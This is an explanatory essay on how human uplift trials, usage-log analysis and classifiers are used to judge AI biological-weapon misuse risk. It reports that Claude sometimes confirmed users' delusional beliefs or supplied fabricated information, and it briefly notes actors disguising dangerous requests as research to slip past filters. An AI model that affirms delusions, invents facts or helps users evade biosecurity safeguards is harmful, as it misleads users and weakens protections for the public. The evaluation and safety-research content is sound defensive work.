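# How much small human-subject studies can tell us about AI misuse at scale

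## The decision the evidence has to serve

A human uplift study is an experiment that measures how much an artificial intelligence (AI) system changes what people can achieve. Researchers give the same task to people who have the system and to a control group that does not. The difference between the two groups' results is the uplift. AI developers run these studies before they release a model, mainly to learn whether it would help someone make a biological or chemical weapon. The studies are small. Some have had eight participants, and a laboratory trial with 153 counts as large.

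Misuse means using an AI system with intent to harm or in a way that breaks the law. It is rare and mostly hidden, and a popular model has many millions of users, so a developer has to reason from a few volunteers to a tiny minority of those users. Other kinds of evidence can also inform the developer's decision. Log analysis is the study of records of real conversations with a released model, usually by automated classifiers that sort them by topic and apparent intent. In a red-team competition, many people try to make a model break its rules, often for prizes. An incident database is a public or official collection of reported harms involving AI.

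### Claude Opus 4

In May 2025 the AI company Anthropic released Claude Sonnet 4 under its AI Safety Level 2 standard and Claude Opus 4, the stronger model, under Level 3. Level 3 adds tighter security around the model and protections against its giving help with weapons. According to Anthropic's *System Card* (2025), the company had not established that Opus 4 was capable enough to need Level 3 but could not rule it out, and it described the step as precautionary and provisional.

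Part of the evidence came from a trial in which groups of 8 to 10 people had up to two days to draft a full plan for acquiring a biological weapon. The control group had basic internet resources. The other groups had the internet and a Claude model, either Sonnet 4 or Opus 4, without the safeguards a developer uses to stop misuse (refusal training, filters, monitoring and account bans). The consulting firm Deloitte graded the plans against a detailed rubric. The control group averaged 25%, the Sonnet 4 group 42% and the Opus 4 group 63%. Anthropic expressed these results as uplifts of 1.70 times and 2.53 times over the control group.

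Anthropic considered an uplift of 2.8 times or less acceptable and expected significant additional risk at 5 times or more. Opus 4's uplift was in the acceptable range, but Anthropic tightened the protections anyway because the result was too close to the limit.

That caution looks right, because the averages for the control group and for Opus 4 each have a margin of 13 percentage points. If the control group's true average were 38%, the top of its range, the uplift of Opus 4 would be about 1.7 times. If it were 12%, the uplift would be about 5.3 times. Uncertainty about one group of at most ten people could therefore move the result from comfortably acceptable to past the upper limit. Researchers usually express this uncertainty formally as a confidence interval, a range built by a method that covers the true value in a stated share of repeated studies, typically 95%.

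The score is also hard to interpret. Every participant's plan, with or without Claude, contained at least one critical failure. If one critical failure is enough to make a plan unworkable, nobody in the trial produced a working plan, so Claude raised rubric scores by 38 points without increasing the number of working plans. Which measure matters depends on whether a real adversary would notice the failure and repair it, and a two-day writing exercise cannot test that.

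The trial was one of several pieces of evidence behind the decision. Deloitte's biosecurity staff questioned the models over three days and saw substantially increased risk from Opus 4 in some parts of the process. On one long automated virology task, Opus 4 scored 0.83, above the 0.80 that Anthropic had set as a sign of Level 3 capability. On a set of 33 knowledge questions, it beat experts on 17, far short of the 27 that would have caused concern. Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Officer and chief executive weighed this mixed evidence and made the final decision.

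Anthropic also ran a laboratory pilot in 2024. *Why do we take LLMs seriously as a potential source of biorisk?* (2025) reports that eight people worked through basic biology procedures, some with Claude and some with only the internet. The pilot showed no sign of uplift, but everybody did surprisingly well, which left little room for the AI to help. A null result means little without statistical power, the probability that a study detects an effect of a given size if the effect is real. With eight people and easy tasks, that probability is low for anything but a very large effect, and Anthropic considered the pilot weak evidence either way.

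Both studies also raise the question of external validity, which is how far a result holds for other people, tasks, models and times. The planning trial tested writing, but a real attempt also takes materials, persistence and tacit knowledge, which is practical skill that is hard to put into words. Anthropic wrote that it was unsure how uplift on a test translates into uplift in the world, and that its best estimates rested on a probabilistic model.

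### Known weapons and novel ones

By 2026 Anthropic had replaced the single question about Opus 4 with two. The system card for Claude Mythos 5.1, dated 1 September 2026, defines the threshold CB-1 as the ability to significantly help people with basic technical backgrounds, such as an undergraduate science degree, to make or obtain and then use known chemical or biological weapons with catastrophic potential. CB-2 concerns novel weapons, and a model crosses it if a well-resourced team could use the model in place of one of the few world-leading specialists the team would otherwise have to recruit.

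Anthropic no longer waits for proof that a model has crossed the CB-1 threshold. It says nobody can tell with full confidence whether a model has, and it treats its strongest models as if they have, applying the matching protections, including classifiers that check conversations in real time. The dispute now is over CB-2, which Anthropic has concluded each time that its models do not cross. Earlier in the year, it wrote that this was "a much less clear judgment than for previous models" in the case of Claude Mythos 5, and that without safeguards the model could significantly uplift well-resourced adversaries. It reached the same verdict on Claude Opus 5 in July. In September, Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5 again put the model over CB-1 and under CB-2, because it shared several of the weaknesses that had kept Mythos 5.1 below CB-2.

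The threshold changed in between. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, lists an updated version for novel weapons. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*, the old wording covered AI that could "significantly help" such actors, and the new wording covers AI that can "functionally substitute" for scarce human expertise. The change affects which kind of study is needed. An experiment with a control group can measure help, but testing for substitution requires comparing the model, or people using it, with the world's leading specialists, of whom there are few.

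The human evidence on Mythos 5.1 was thin. Experts developed attack scenarios with the model and rated its uplift from 0 to 4, where 4 means insights that only a world-leading expert could supply. Two chemistry experts found the model comparable to a knowledgeable specialist, while a third gave it 0. The biologists' median was 2, and no expert gave a 4. The three chemists disagreed so much that adding a fourth could have changed the overall result. Anthropic bases its verdict on recurring faults rather than an average rating. It cites weak original ideas, poor strategic judgement, and mistakes that only an expert would catch.

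In a tabletop exercise, five biologists with doctorates, each paired with an expert in using language models, had 16 hours to design a defence against a hypothetical engineered crop disease. Two of the five teams included specialists in plant disease. Graders could not reliably tell these teams from the others, and the best team without a specialist beat one of the specialist teams on every measure, which is some evidence that the model closes gaps in expertise. But every team had the model, so the only evidence of how they would have done without it is the participants' opinion. Seven of nine thought the task would have been impossible.

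Outside reviewers of the published evidence agreed that Mythos 5.1 probably falls short of CB-2. They also noted that the expert evaluations may have involved fewer than ten people, and objected that Anthropic had disclosed no independent assessment of the chemical and biological risk.

Two months later, the numbers were larger and the method was much the same. On 9 November 2026, Anthropic released one underlying model in two forms (*Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2*, 2026). Fable 5.2 has strong biology and cybersecurity safeguards and is available to everybody, while Mythos 5.2 is for organisations that apply for access. In *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (2026), the commentator Zvi Mowshowitz quotes the system card's evidence on novel weapons. Two scenarios had 16 participants each, and 13 in one and 14 in the other said they could not have finished in the 16 hours without the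 model. Graders estimated that reproducing the work without the model would take 15 working days, compared with 8.4 for work done with Opus 5.5. No report scored above 3 out of 10 for feasibility.

Mowshowitz agrees that the model stays below CB-2. But he complains that Anthropic has not made clear what score would have put it above, and he doubts that this way of testing would catch a sudden jump in ability before it happened. The first point is more damaging for small studies. The Opus 4 trial had published limits, so readers could check how near the result came to them and how much the margins mattered. Readers can't do that with a feasibility score of 3 out of 10 without a stated threshold.

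### From a test score to expected harm

None of these scores is a forecast of harm. To get from one to the other, a developer has to combine the effect of the AI on a single person with the number of people who would try to misuse it and get through. An accounting identity, a formula that is true by definition, sets out the steps:

**expected extra harmful successes = users × share who try × share who get past the safeguards × (success rate with the AI − success rate without it)**

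Each factor applies only to the people who remain after the previous one. The share who get past the safeguards is a share of those who try, and both success rates are for those who get past. People who can defeat a filter may well be more capable than the average person who tries. The last term is the success rate with the AI minus the success rate without it, called the baseline rate, because some attempts would succeed anyway. The baseline rate is zero for a person who would never have started without the AI.

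As an invented example, suppose a model has 100 million users and one in a million tries to use it to cause a particular harm in a given year. If 20% of those 100 people get past the safeguards, and the AI raises their chance of success from 1% to 3%, it adds 20 × 0.02 = 0.4 successes a year on average.

Because the factors are multiplied together, a tenfold error in any of them produces a tenfold error in the answer, except in one case where a share reaches its maximum.

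| Factor | Value in the example | Extra successes if the true value is ten times higher | Extra successes if it is ten times lower |
|---|---|---|---|
| Users | 100 million | 4 | 0.04 |
| Share who try | 1 in a million | 4 | 0.04 |
| Share who get past the safeguards | 20% | 2, since the share cannot exceed 100% | 0.04 |
| Gain in success rate | 2 percentage points | 4 | 0.04 |

Errors in the factors also multiply. If the share who try and the gain in success rate are both ten times higher than assumed, the answer is 40, and if both are ten times lower, it is 0.004. Estimating one factor precisely does little to narrow the range of the total while another factor remains a guess.

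Multiplying the expected number of extra successes by the loss from each gives the expected loss. At $10,000 per success, 0.4 extra successes a year cost $4,000 in expectation, and at $1 billion per success they cost $400 million. Anthropic, in a passage quoted in Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Risk Report*, estimates that a 1% yearly chance of an event as damaging as COVID-19 amounts to upwards of hundreds of billions of dollars in expected damage. A developer may therefore restrict a model over a harm that will most likely never occur.

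Anthropic multiplies probabilities in a similar way for novel weapons, with different factors. Mowshowitz reports that the company estimates each dangerous actor has a 1% to 10% chance of making a well-resourced attempt, each attempt has a 1% to 10% chance of success, and a successful weapon has a 5% to 20% chance of being used per decade. The low ends give 1 in 200,000 and the high ends 1 in 500. The product spans a factor of 400, although none of the three ranges spans more than a factor of ten. Mowshowitz thinks several of the inputs are too low, and notes that the chance of success must depend on how much the AI helps.

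The identity also shows why a ratio such as 2.53 is hard to use. In the invented example, success triples from 1% to 3%. If it tripled from 0.01% to 0.03%, the same 20 people would produce 0.004 extra successes, and if it tripled from 10% to 30%, they would produce 4. The ratio is the same in all three cases, but the harm differs by up to a factor of a thousand. If a study reports only the ratio and not the baseline success rate, readers can't calculate the identity's last factor.

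### Which evidence fills in which factor

The developer can count its users, but it needs the four kinds of evidence to estimate the other terms in the formula. Each kind helps estimate a different term.

Human uplift studies estimate the last factor, the gain in success rate. The best form is the randomised controlled trial, which assigns the AI by chance, so any difference in skill or motivation between the two groups is due to luck. Anthropic's removal of the safeguards for the planning trial makes sense for this purpose, because it sets aside the third factor and isolates the effect of the model's help. The trial therefore cannot measure how many people would get past the safeguards. Nor can it show how many members of the public would choose to attempt the task, because its volunteers were assigned it.

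Log analysis estimates the prevalence of attempted misuse, as a share of conversations or users. It draws on the real population and covers far more people than any experiment could. But it is weak at identifying intent, because much legitimate biology resembles dangerous biology. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* warns that sophisticated actors exploit this resemblance to pass off dangerous tasks as ordinary research. A classifier will miss some of these people and flag some honest scientists, so the count can be too low or too high, and the people it misses may be the most capable.

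Red-team competitions test the safeguards. They usually report the attack success rate, which is the share of attempts that made the model break a rule. But the formula uses a share of people, and one person may try many times, so the two figures can differ widely. The two versions of the November 2026 model, Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2, show why this factor needs its own evidence. They would help equally without restrictions, but they differ in their safeguards and in who has access.

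Incident records give a partial count of the outcome in the equation. Developers' reports can add to them. The Washington Examiner's *Anthropic sounds alarm on AI models being misused to develop biological weapons* describes a 154-page report in which Anthropic set out several real cases. Such records include only what somebody noticed and chose to disclose, and they do not separate extra harm from harm that would have happened anyway. In the invented example, the 20 people who get past the safeguards succeed 3% of the time, which makes an average of 0.6 successes a year, and 0.2 of those would have occurred without the AI. Even a perfect record of those 20 people would show no successes in slightly more than half of all years.

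## The case for controlled trials with people

The last factor in the formula, the gain in success rate, compares how often people succeed with an AI to how often the same people would have succeeded without it. Researchers can't observe both, because a person who has worked through a problem with the AI can't go back and attempt it fresh. They have to estimate the missing result from other people, and the case for controlled trials begins with how to choose those people.

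### Why chance should decide who gets the AI

People who choose to use an AI tend to differ from people who don't. They may be keener, better with computers or further along already. A comparison of users with non-users therefore mixes the effect of the AI with differences that existed before anyone used it:

**users' success rate − non-users' success rate = effect of the AI on its users + (success rate the users would have had without it − non-users' success rate)**

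As an invented example, suppose 1,000 amateurs attempt a task and the AI makes no difference. Half of them are keen and succeed 10% of the time, and the other half are casual and succeed 2% of the time. If 80% of the keen people and 20% of the casual ones use the AI, its users succeed 8.4% of the time and non-users 3.6%, so the AI seems to have more than doubled the success rate. If a coin toss decides who gets the AI, each group has about as many keen people as casual ones, and both succeed about 6% of the time. Random assignment makes the two groups' underlying chances of success equal on average, even when those chances depend on traits the researchers never thought to measure, which is its great advantage over adjusting for known differences afterwards.

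According to *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026), a proposed set of standards for such studies, decisions about deployment and safety thresholds need this kind of causal evidence. An organisation that adopts AI may improve at the same time for unrelated reasons. *RCTs for Frontier AI Governance* (Paskov, Wei and colleagues, 2026) points out that red-teaming also often lacks the controlled structure needed for a reliable causal estimate. A tester may extract alarming advice from a model, but nobody knows what the same tester would have found with a search engine.

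Paskov and Wei, of the research institute RAND, and their colleagues interviewed 16 people who had run uplift studies. The interviews covered 16 studies, all but one randomised controlled trials. The smallest had fewer than 20 participants and the largest nearly 5,000, with a median of 110. Seven were about worst-case misuse. The researchers did not expect to publish three of the studies, for commercial or security reasons.

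### Why the test needs people

An attacker has to get the knowledge out of the model and then act on it, and a test of the model alone leaves out both steps. Luca Righetti of METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, gives the example of OpenAI's o3, which in early 2025 outscored 94% of expert virologists on troubleshooting questions in their own specialities. But it was unclear whether a novice could use such a model to do laboratory work they couldn't otherwise do.

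Righetti argues that benchmarks, which are fixed sets of test questions, used to help rule out danger. As long as models knew less than experts, a low score was reassuring. Models now beat the experts on most of these benchmarks, and a high score does not show that a beginner could do the work. Active Site's *Does frontier AI enhance novices in molecular biology?* compares the problem to driving, where memorising the manual doesn't necessarily predict how somebody will handle a car. (Active Site is a nonprofit that measures what AI can do in synthetic biology.)

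Another, more specific reason to expect a gap is that experts write the benchmark questions in technical language, while a novice may not know what to ask, notice that an answer is wrong or incomplete, or know how to follow it up. A trial measures the model and the user together, which is what matters for misuse by amateurs.

### The Active Site trial

The best example of a controlled trial with people is reported in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026). Active Site ran the trial in Cambridge, Massachusetts, between 26 June and 22 August 2025, and Righetti was one of the paper's senior authors. The trial is the largest public test of whether AI helps novices in a wet lab, meaning a physical biology laboratory.

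The 153 participants had at most two weeks of hands-on experience with the main techniques. Most were undergraduates, and about half studied biological subjects. They could attend 39 four-hour sessions over eight weeks and were paid by the hour. They worked alone on five tasks that together stand in for the process of building a virus from its genetic sequence. All the materials were low-risk, and the virus in the trial does not cause disease. Staff gave goals but no instructions, so participants had to work out what to do and which supplies to use.

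All participants first took a four-hour course on using AI. An independent statistician then assigned 77 people to the AI group and 76 to the control group, using a public source of random numbers. Both groups could use the internet, but the control group's devices and network blocked AI tools. The AI group could use any of the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, without their usual safety classifiers.

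The researchers took two further precautions against their own bias. They pre-registered the trial, filing its design and main measure of success before participants began. They also blinded the assessment. Two coordinators collected the samples from both groups and shuffled them, so the staff who judged them did not know which participants had used AI. The participants themselves did know, which no design could have avoided.

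The team lowered the pass mark for virus production to a fifth of its original level, because participants had too little material to reach it, and replaced its planned statistical test with one that suits small numbers of successes. It made both changes before anyone analysing the data knew who had been in which group, so it could not have picked them to favour a result. This blinding matters because one of the funders was the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body of AI developers, and staff at several developers helped with the design. The funders advised but had no authority over the study.

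The main measure was success at all three core tasks. Four of the 77 people in the AI group managed it, as did five of the 76 in the control group.

| Task | Internet and AI | Internet only |
|---|---|---|
| Measuring small volumes of liquid (warm-up) | 82% | 78% |
| Growing cells (core) | 69% | 55% |
| Assembling DNA (core) | 16% | 18% |
| Producing a virus (core) | 18% | 12% |
| Measuring genetic material (extension) | 10% | 7% |
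| All three core tasks | 5.2% | 6.6% |

The risk ratio, which is the AI group's success rate divided by the control group's, was 0.79 for the core sequence, with a 95% confidence interval of 0.24 to 2.62. The data are compatible with the AI cutting the success rate to about a quarter or more than doubling it. If the AI had no effect, chance would produce a result at least this favourable to the AI group about 76% of the time.

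The release formula uses a difference rather than a ratio. The best estimate is a loss of 1.4 percentage points, but by a standard approximation, the true difference could be anywhere from about 10 points worse to 7 points better. The invented example with 100 million users assumed a gain of 2 points, which a trial this small could not distinguish from zero. Active Site warns that one or two lucky participants can swing the result. Two more completions in the AI group would have moved the ratio from 0.79 to 1.18. Far fewer people finished than the team had planned for, so the trial had little power to detect any but large effects.

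The clearest sign that AI helped was in growing cells, where 68.8% of the AI group succeeded, compared with 55.3% of the control group. The AI group also succeeded about six days sooner and needed fewer attempts. The P value, the probability of a difference at least this large in the AI's favour if the AI had no effect, was 0.059, just above the conventional threshold of 0.05. Among the 128 people who kept up their attendance, the gap was wider: 79.7% of the AI group succeeded, compared with 62.5% of the control group, with a P value of 0.025.

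A statistician might reasonably distrust the second figure because people decided whether to keep attending after they were assigned to groups, so random assignment no longer guarantees that the groups are alike. Hong and colleagues also tested four tasks separately without correcting for the number of tests, which raises the odds that at least one result looks good by chance. *Principles and Guidelines* proposes a significance threshold of 0.005 for new causal claims, and neither figure is close to it. The finding on cells is a reasonable lead to test in the next trial.

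### The pooled estimate and the intermediate steps

Only nine people completed the core sequence, so most of the trial's information was in its other results. Hong and colleagues therefore fitted a statistical model to all 765 results, one for each participant's success or failure on each of the five tasks. The model estimates each participant's skill and each task's difficulty. It lets the AI's effect vary between tasks but pulls the separate effects towards a shared average, so the estimate for a task with few successes also draws on results from the other tasks.

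This Bayesian model gives a probability for each possible size of the effect. Its 95% credible interval contains the true value with 95% probability if the model's assumptions are right. For the core sequence, the model estimates a risk ratio of 1.32, with an interval from 0.69 to 2.35. For a "typical" task, meaning a hypothetical new one similar to the five in the trial, it estimates 1.42, with an interval from 0.74 to 2.62. Under the model, the probability that the AI helps at all on such a task is 85.5%.

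The raw result for the core sequence points slightly against the AI, and the pooled estimate points modestly in its favour. They don't conflict, since both ranges include no effect and a doubling. The pooled estimate uses more of the data, but the team chose this analysis after the trial, and five tasks give only weak support for a claim about a typical one. The estimate is most useful for its upper end, which makes a fivefold improvement on the average task look very unlikely for novices using mid-2025 models.

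The team also divided the four tasks other than the warm-up into 22 smaller steps in total and counted how many people completed each step. The AI group did better on all but one, the last step of assembling DNA. The team used another model to estimate, for each task, the probability that AI users tended to get further than the control group. These estimates ranged from 81% to 96%.

A score of 21 out of 22 is weaker evidence than it would be if the steps were separate experiments, because the same people take them in order and nobody can complete a late step without the early ones. If the AI group happened to include a few more of the able people, they would raise its count at step after step. Still, the pattern is relevant to misuse, because the trial stopped after eight weeks and somebody who had got further by then might have finished with more time.

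The trial's findings about how people used the AI support the argument for testing people, because no benchmark could have produced them. Participants in the AI group sent an average of 23 prompts a day, but 40% of them never uploaded an image, although a photograph is often the easiest way to show what has gone wrong in a laboratory. Heavier users were not significantly more likely to succeed at growing cells. Both groups named YouTube as their most helpful resource, ahead of any single AI model. Between the second and eighth weeks, the AI group became less confident that AI was helping, while the control group became more convinced that AI would have helped them.

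Before Anthropic released Claude Opus 4, it ran a planning trial in which people with the model scored 2.53 times as high on written plans as the control group. Opus 4 was also among the models in the Active Site trial, where the AI group did no better than the control group at finishing the core work. The trials had different participants, tasks and measures, so comparing them can't isolate the reason for the different results. But the comparison does give developers reason to hesitate before assuming that people who write better plans with AI will also do better in the lab.

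### What the result changed

A trial is useful to a decision-maker if its result changes what well-informed people believe. *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, by Parry, Williams and colleagues, describes a survey the Forecasting Research Institute used to test this. Before the results of a wet-lab trial were known, the institute asked 77 people to predict them: 30 superforecasters (people with a record of accurate predictions), 30 biosecurity experts and 17 virologists.

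The median forecast was that 12% of the control group and 27% of the AI group would complete the core tasks. The actual figures were 6.6% and 5.2%. Virologists were furthest off, with medians of 30% and 40%, and superforecasters were closest, with 8% and 16%. The forecaster groups are small and the differences between them are noisy, but all three groups expected the AI to help and overestimated how many novices would succeed.

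The error about the control group may be as important as the error about AI. Experts had long disagreed about how far a novice could get in a laboratory without a teacher. The trial provided a baseline rate for later estimates of uplift, at least for these tasks and this amount of time. Righetti counts this baseline as one of the trial's two main contributions, along with the surprising result about AI.

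In the survey, forecasters also estimated the probability that humans would cause, by accident or on purpose, a disease outbreak in 2028 with at least 100,000 deaths or $1 trillion in damage. Three months after the first round, 65 of the forecasters answered again, now knowing the result. Their median estimate fell from 0.3% to 0.2%. Twenty-six lowered their estimate, 30 left it unchanged and nine raised it.

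The forecasters also considered a hypothetical repeat of the trial in which 25% of the AI group succeeded and 5% of the control group, a fivefold uplift. Their median estimate of the outbreak risk rose from 0.3% to 0.7%. With a success rate of 50%, it was 1.3%. These estimates lie close to a straight line, which extends to a risk of about 0.2% at a success rate of zero. A rough interpretation is that the forecasters attributed most of today's risk to causes other than novices with AI, such as laboratory accidents and skilled attackers, which would explain why a fivefold uplift only about doubled their estimate.

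The trial measured how many volunteers completed three tasks, so none of these percentages measures risk. To estimate the risk of an outbreak, a forecaster also has to guess the formula's other factors and whether people could obtain materials, avoid detection and make something that would spread. Parry and colleagues acknowledge that estimating risk from the trial requires judgements about factors outside it. *AI Biosecurity Benchmarks and Real-World Risk* (Turner, 2026) examines the gap between biosecurity evaluations and estimates of real-world risk.

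The spread of the answers shows how much guesswork is involved. In the first round, a quarter of the forecasters put the outbreak risk at 0.005% or less and another quarter put it at 1% or more, a 200-fold gap. The fall in the median is tiny by comparison, and the trial may not have caused all of it. Before answering again, the forecasters had also seen one another's predictions, and three months had passed. The survey had no control group of forecasters who never learned the result, so it has the weakness that random assignment is meant to fix. The range of estimates narrowed considerably in the second round, but this could have happened because the forecasters learned something or because they saw what others thought.

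The survey is therefore good evidence that the trial informed expert opinion, but it is only weak evidence about the size of the risk. It still has some value for a release decision, because someone has to estimate the missing factors, and it is better to write those guesses down, along with the trial result that would change them, than to leave them implicit.

### Righetti's lessons

Righetti strongly advocates these trials but acknowledges their limits. The Active Site trial directly addressed only one threat model (an account of who might cause harm and how), in which a novice uses AI to do laboratory work that would otherwise be impossible. It did not test whether AI helps a team of experts design something new, which is the question behind Anthropic's CB-2 threshold. Such a trial would be much harder to run because experts are harder to recruit, success at original research is harder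 to define, and the work needs closer oversight. Righetti wants researchers to start piloting designs now.

Time is another obstacle, because a developer usually has days or a few weeks between finishing a model and releasing it, and the trial occupied a team of four for more than a year. Four new frontier models came out while the participants were working. The AI group received some of these during the trial, GPT-5 on day 28 and Claude Opus 4.1 on day 35. The trial therefore measured the effect of access to a changing collection of models, and its results can't be used to work out what any one model contributed.

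Controlled trials can come too late to inform decisions about a new model. The Opus 4 trial began a month after the model's release, and Hong and colleagues published the results in February 2026, about nine months after the decision those results could have informed. Righetti suggests running trials perhaps twice a year to check the quicker tests that accompany each release. This works only if the developer can tighten the safeguards afterwards, which it can't do once people have downloaded the model.

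Money is less of a problem than one might expect. The trial cost $1.9 million, or about $12,400 per participant, which falls between the $0.4 million and $2.9 million that Righetti puts as the costs of two leading biology benchmarks. Righetti thinks the real shortage is of people who can run a trial well. Most of a trial's costs are fixed, so giving the participants another model adds little. But measuring each model separately requires a separate group for each, and therefore more participants.

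Righetti also urges developers to build safeguards before a trial shows that they need them, because good ones take months to develop and test. If the safeguards are already in place when the results arrive, developers can use the trial mainly to check whether those safeguards are still necessary or too weak. Anthropic largely took this approach with Opus 4.

Righetti says nobody yet knows whether trials overestimate or underestimate the effect of AI outside the laboratory. Participants may be slow to learn how to use a model well, and other companies may take months to build tools that make it more useful. Either would make a trial's estimate too low. Hong and colleagues likewise warn against treating their result as an estimate of the worst case. Righetti calls trials "first among equals" and wants policymakers to weigh them alongside the other evidence. This is more modest than the argument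 from random assignment might suggest, and it seems right. Random assignment allows a fair comparison between two groups in one trial, but it can't make the volunteers resemble attackers or keep the models up to date.

### Waiting for a repeat

Active Site has committed to repeating the trial, but nobody appears to have published a repeat with 2026 models by early December 2026. The nearest recent work is a pilot described in METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026). Researchers randomly assigned people to one of two Anthropic models, Fable 5 or the older Opus 4.6, and gave them eight hours of active work to make a piece of AI training software run faster. People with Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to match what the others did in eight. The pilot shows that researchers can randomise people to recent models quickly, but it measures the advantage of one AI over another and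 has no bearing on misuse.

After learning the 2025 result, the surveyed forecasters predicted that 7% of the AI group would complete the core tasks in a 2026 repeat of the laboratory trial, rising to 11% in 2030. But in *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?*, Rodriguez, Mak and colleagues (2026) think future studies could find greater uplift, because 2026 models no longer make several of the mistakes that misled participants in 2025.

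## The case for analysing records of real use

A new trial takes months to recruit and run, but the company that operates a model already holds records of how people use it. Unlike a trial's volunteers, the people in those records chose their own tasks, so the records can help the company estimate the share of users who try to misuse the model.

Records of real use also provide much larger samples. If one person in 10,000 would misuse a model, a group of 153 people, the size of the Active Site trial, has about a 1.5% chance of including at least one such person. A sample of 1.5 million conversations with misuse at the same rate would contain about 150 cases. Samples of this order are now routine. For example, Anthropic has studied about 400,000 sessions with its coding tool, from about 235,000 people.

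A provider can also repeat the same analysis on a new sample whenever the model or the world changes. Anthropic's *Preparing for the 2026 US midterms* (2026) analysed 250,000 conversations from a single week and found that about 0.51% of US conversations on Claude.ai, the company's consumer app, were about elections or voting. Anthropic's *Looking back on the 2026 midterms* (2026) reports that the share was above 5% on Election Day. A trial would not detect a tenfold change in what people want from a model, and a change that large shows how quickly an estimate of prevalence can go out of date.

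### From conversations to counts

Analysing records of real use requires reading conversations that may contain medical details or an employer's secrets, and there are far too many for a human team to read. *Clio* (Tamkin, McCain and colleagues, 2024) describes a system in which an AI model reads the conversations and analysts see only the patterns. Anthropic now calls the system Anthropic Insights.

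An analyst chooses a sample of conversations and writes questions about them, such as what task the user wants done. A model answers each question for every conversation and is instructed to leave out private details. Each answer is called a facet. Ordinary software can supply the simplest facets, such as the number of messages.

Software then turns each written answer into an embedding, a list of numbers that is similar for texts with similar meanings. The k-means algorithm groups these lists into clusters, placing each list in the cluster whose average is closest to it. Two requests can therefore end up together even if they share no words. Another model uses examples from each cluster to write a title and short summary, then arranges the clusters under broader headings.

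Before an analyst sees anything, Clio discards clusters with too few conversations or accounts. A model then checks the remaining summaries and removes any that still reveal private information. These steps do not guarantee privacy. In *CLIOPATRA*, Annamalai, De Cristofaro and Kairouz (2026) extracted private details from artificial medical chats in a local copy of the system.

Tamkin and colleagues tested Clio on 19,476 artificial conversations they had generated on known topics. Clio assigned 94% of them to the right broad category, compared with 5% for random guessing. An example run on 100,000 conversations cost $48.81. The accuracy result supports Clio's findings about common uses, but a tool that puts 6% of conversations in the wrong category could easily miss a category that makes up 0.01% of them.

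The rule on small clusters also makes rare misuse harder to find. If 1 in 10,000 conversations involves misuse, a sample of 250,000 contains 25 cases, and a minimum cluster size of 50 would remove them all. For safety work, Anthropic therefore switches off the size limits and the final privacy check, and a few authorised staff can trace the results to individual accounts.

### A study of 1.5 million conversations

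Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) used Clio in *Who's in Charge?* to estimate how often a conversation with Claude could disempower the user, that is, leave them with false beliefs, or with judgements and actions that don't reflect their own values. They analysed 1.5 million consumer conversations from 12 to 19 December 2025. They excluded users who showed malicious intent, so their rates are not rates of misuse. But the pattern they looked for is, like misuse, rare and hard to define, so the study is a good test of the method.

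A small model, Claude Haiku 4.5, first removed conversations with little relevance, such as purely technical work. A larger one, Claude Opus 4.5, rated the rest as none, mild, moderate or severe on several scales. On the scale for distorting reality, "severe" means that Claude confirmed a delusional belief or supplied fabricated information. Opus 4.5 gave this rating to 0.076% of conversations, about 1 in 1,300. At an assumed 100 million conversations a day, that would be 76,000 severe conversations.

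The rates varied widely by topic. About 8% of conversations about relationships and lifestyle had moderate or severe potential to disempower the user, compared with less than 1% of those about software development.

Sharma and colleagues also found that 0.048% of conversations (95% confidence interval 0.045% to 0.052%) showed signs that the user had adopted a distorted belief. No trial with 153 people could produce an interval that narrow, but the interval accounts only for sampling error and assumes that the classifier labelled every conversation correctly.

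More than 95% of the classifier's ratings were within one level of a human's, but this is less reassuring than it looks because the scale has only four levels. A classifier that rated every conversation "mild" would be within one level on all except the severe ones, which are of most interest. The initial screening also lost slightly more than 10% of conversations with a moderate or severe rating on any scale. Sharma and colleagues warn against treating their rates as precise.

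### When most flags are false

A classifier's sensitivity is the share of misuse it flags, and its specificity is the share of harmless conversations it doesn't flag. Suppose 1 in 10,000 conversations involves misuse, and a classifier has a sensitivity of 90% and a specificity of 99.9%. In a million conversations, it would flag 90 of the 100 cases of misuse, along with about 1,000 of the 999,900 harmless conversations. Only 90 of its roughly 1,090 flags, or about 8%, would be correct.

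A developer who reported the flagged share as the prevalence would overstate misuse by a factor of eleven. A bigger sample would not help, because false flags grow in step with true ones. But the error can be corrected if the developer knows how often the classifier makes each kind of mistake. The flagged share combines the misuse the classifier catches with the harmless conversations it flags by mistake:

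**flagged share = sensitivity × true prevalence + (1 − specificity) × (1 − true prevalence)**

Solving for the true prevalence gives the correction:

**true prevalence = (flagged share + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1)**

In the example, this is (0.00109 + 0.999 − 1) / (0.9 + 0.999 − 1), or 1 in 10,000, which is correct. The same correction appears in *AuAu* (2026), a benchmark for authoritarian leanings in language models, under the name "adjusted count method".

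The formula's weakness is that a developer has to know the specificity very precisely. The table shows how the result changes in the same example if the developer assumes a slightly wrong value.

| Specificity the developer assumes | Estimated cases of misuse per million conversations |
|---|---|
| 99.89% | −11, which is impossible |
| 99.90% (correct) | 100 |
| 99.91% | 211 |
| 99.95% | 656 |

An error of one hundredth of a percentage point in specificity can double the estimate or push it below zero. To measure specificity, the developer needs harmless conversations with trustworthy labels. A set of 10,000 would produce about ten false flags, give or take six, which is far too imprecise. Errors in sensitivity matter less. If the developer assumes the classifier catches 90% of misuse and it catches only 45%, the estimate is half what it should be.

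The 0.076% rate of severe reality distortion shows how much false flags can matter. If the classifier's specificity were 99.9%, false flags alone would make up about 0.1% of conversations, which is more than it flagged in total. Its specificity must therefore have been above 99.92%. Assuming a sensitivity of 90%, the true rate would be about 0.029% if the specificity was 99.95%, and about 0.073% if it was 99.99%. The published figure could therefore be almost right or more than double the true rate.

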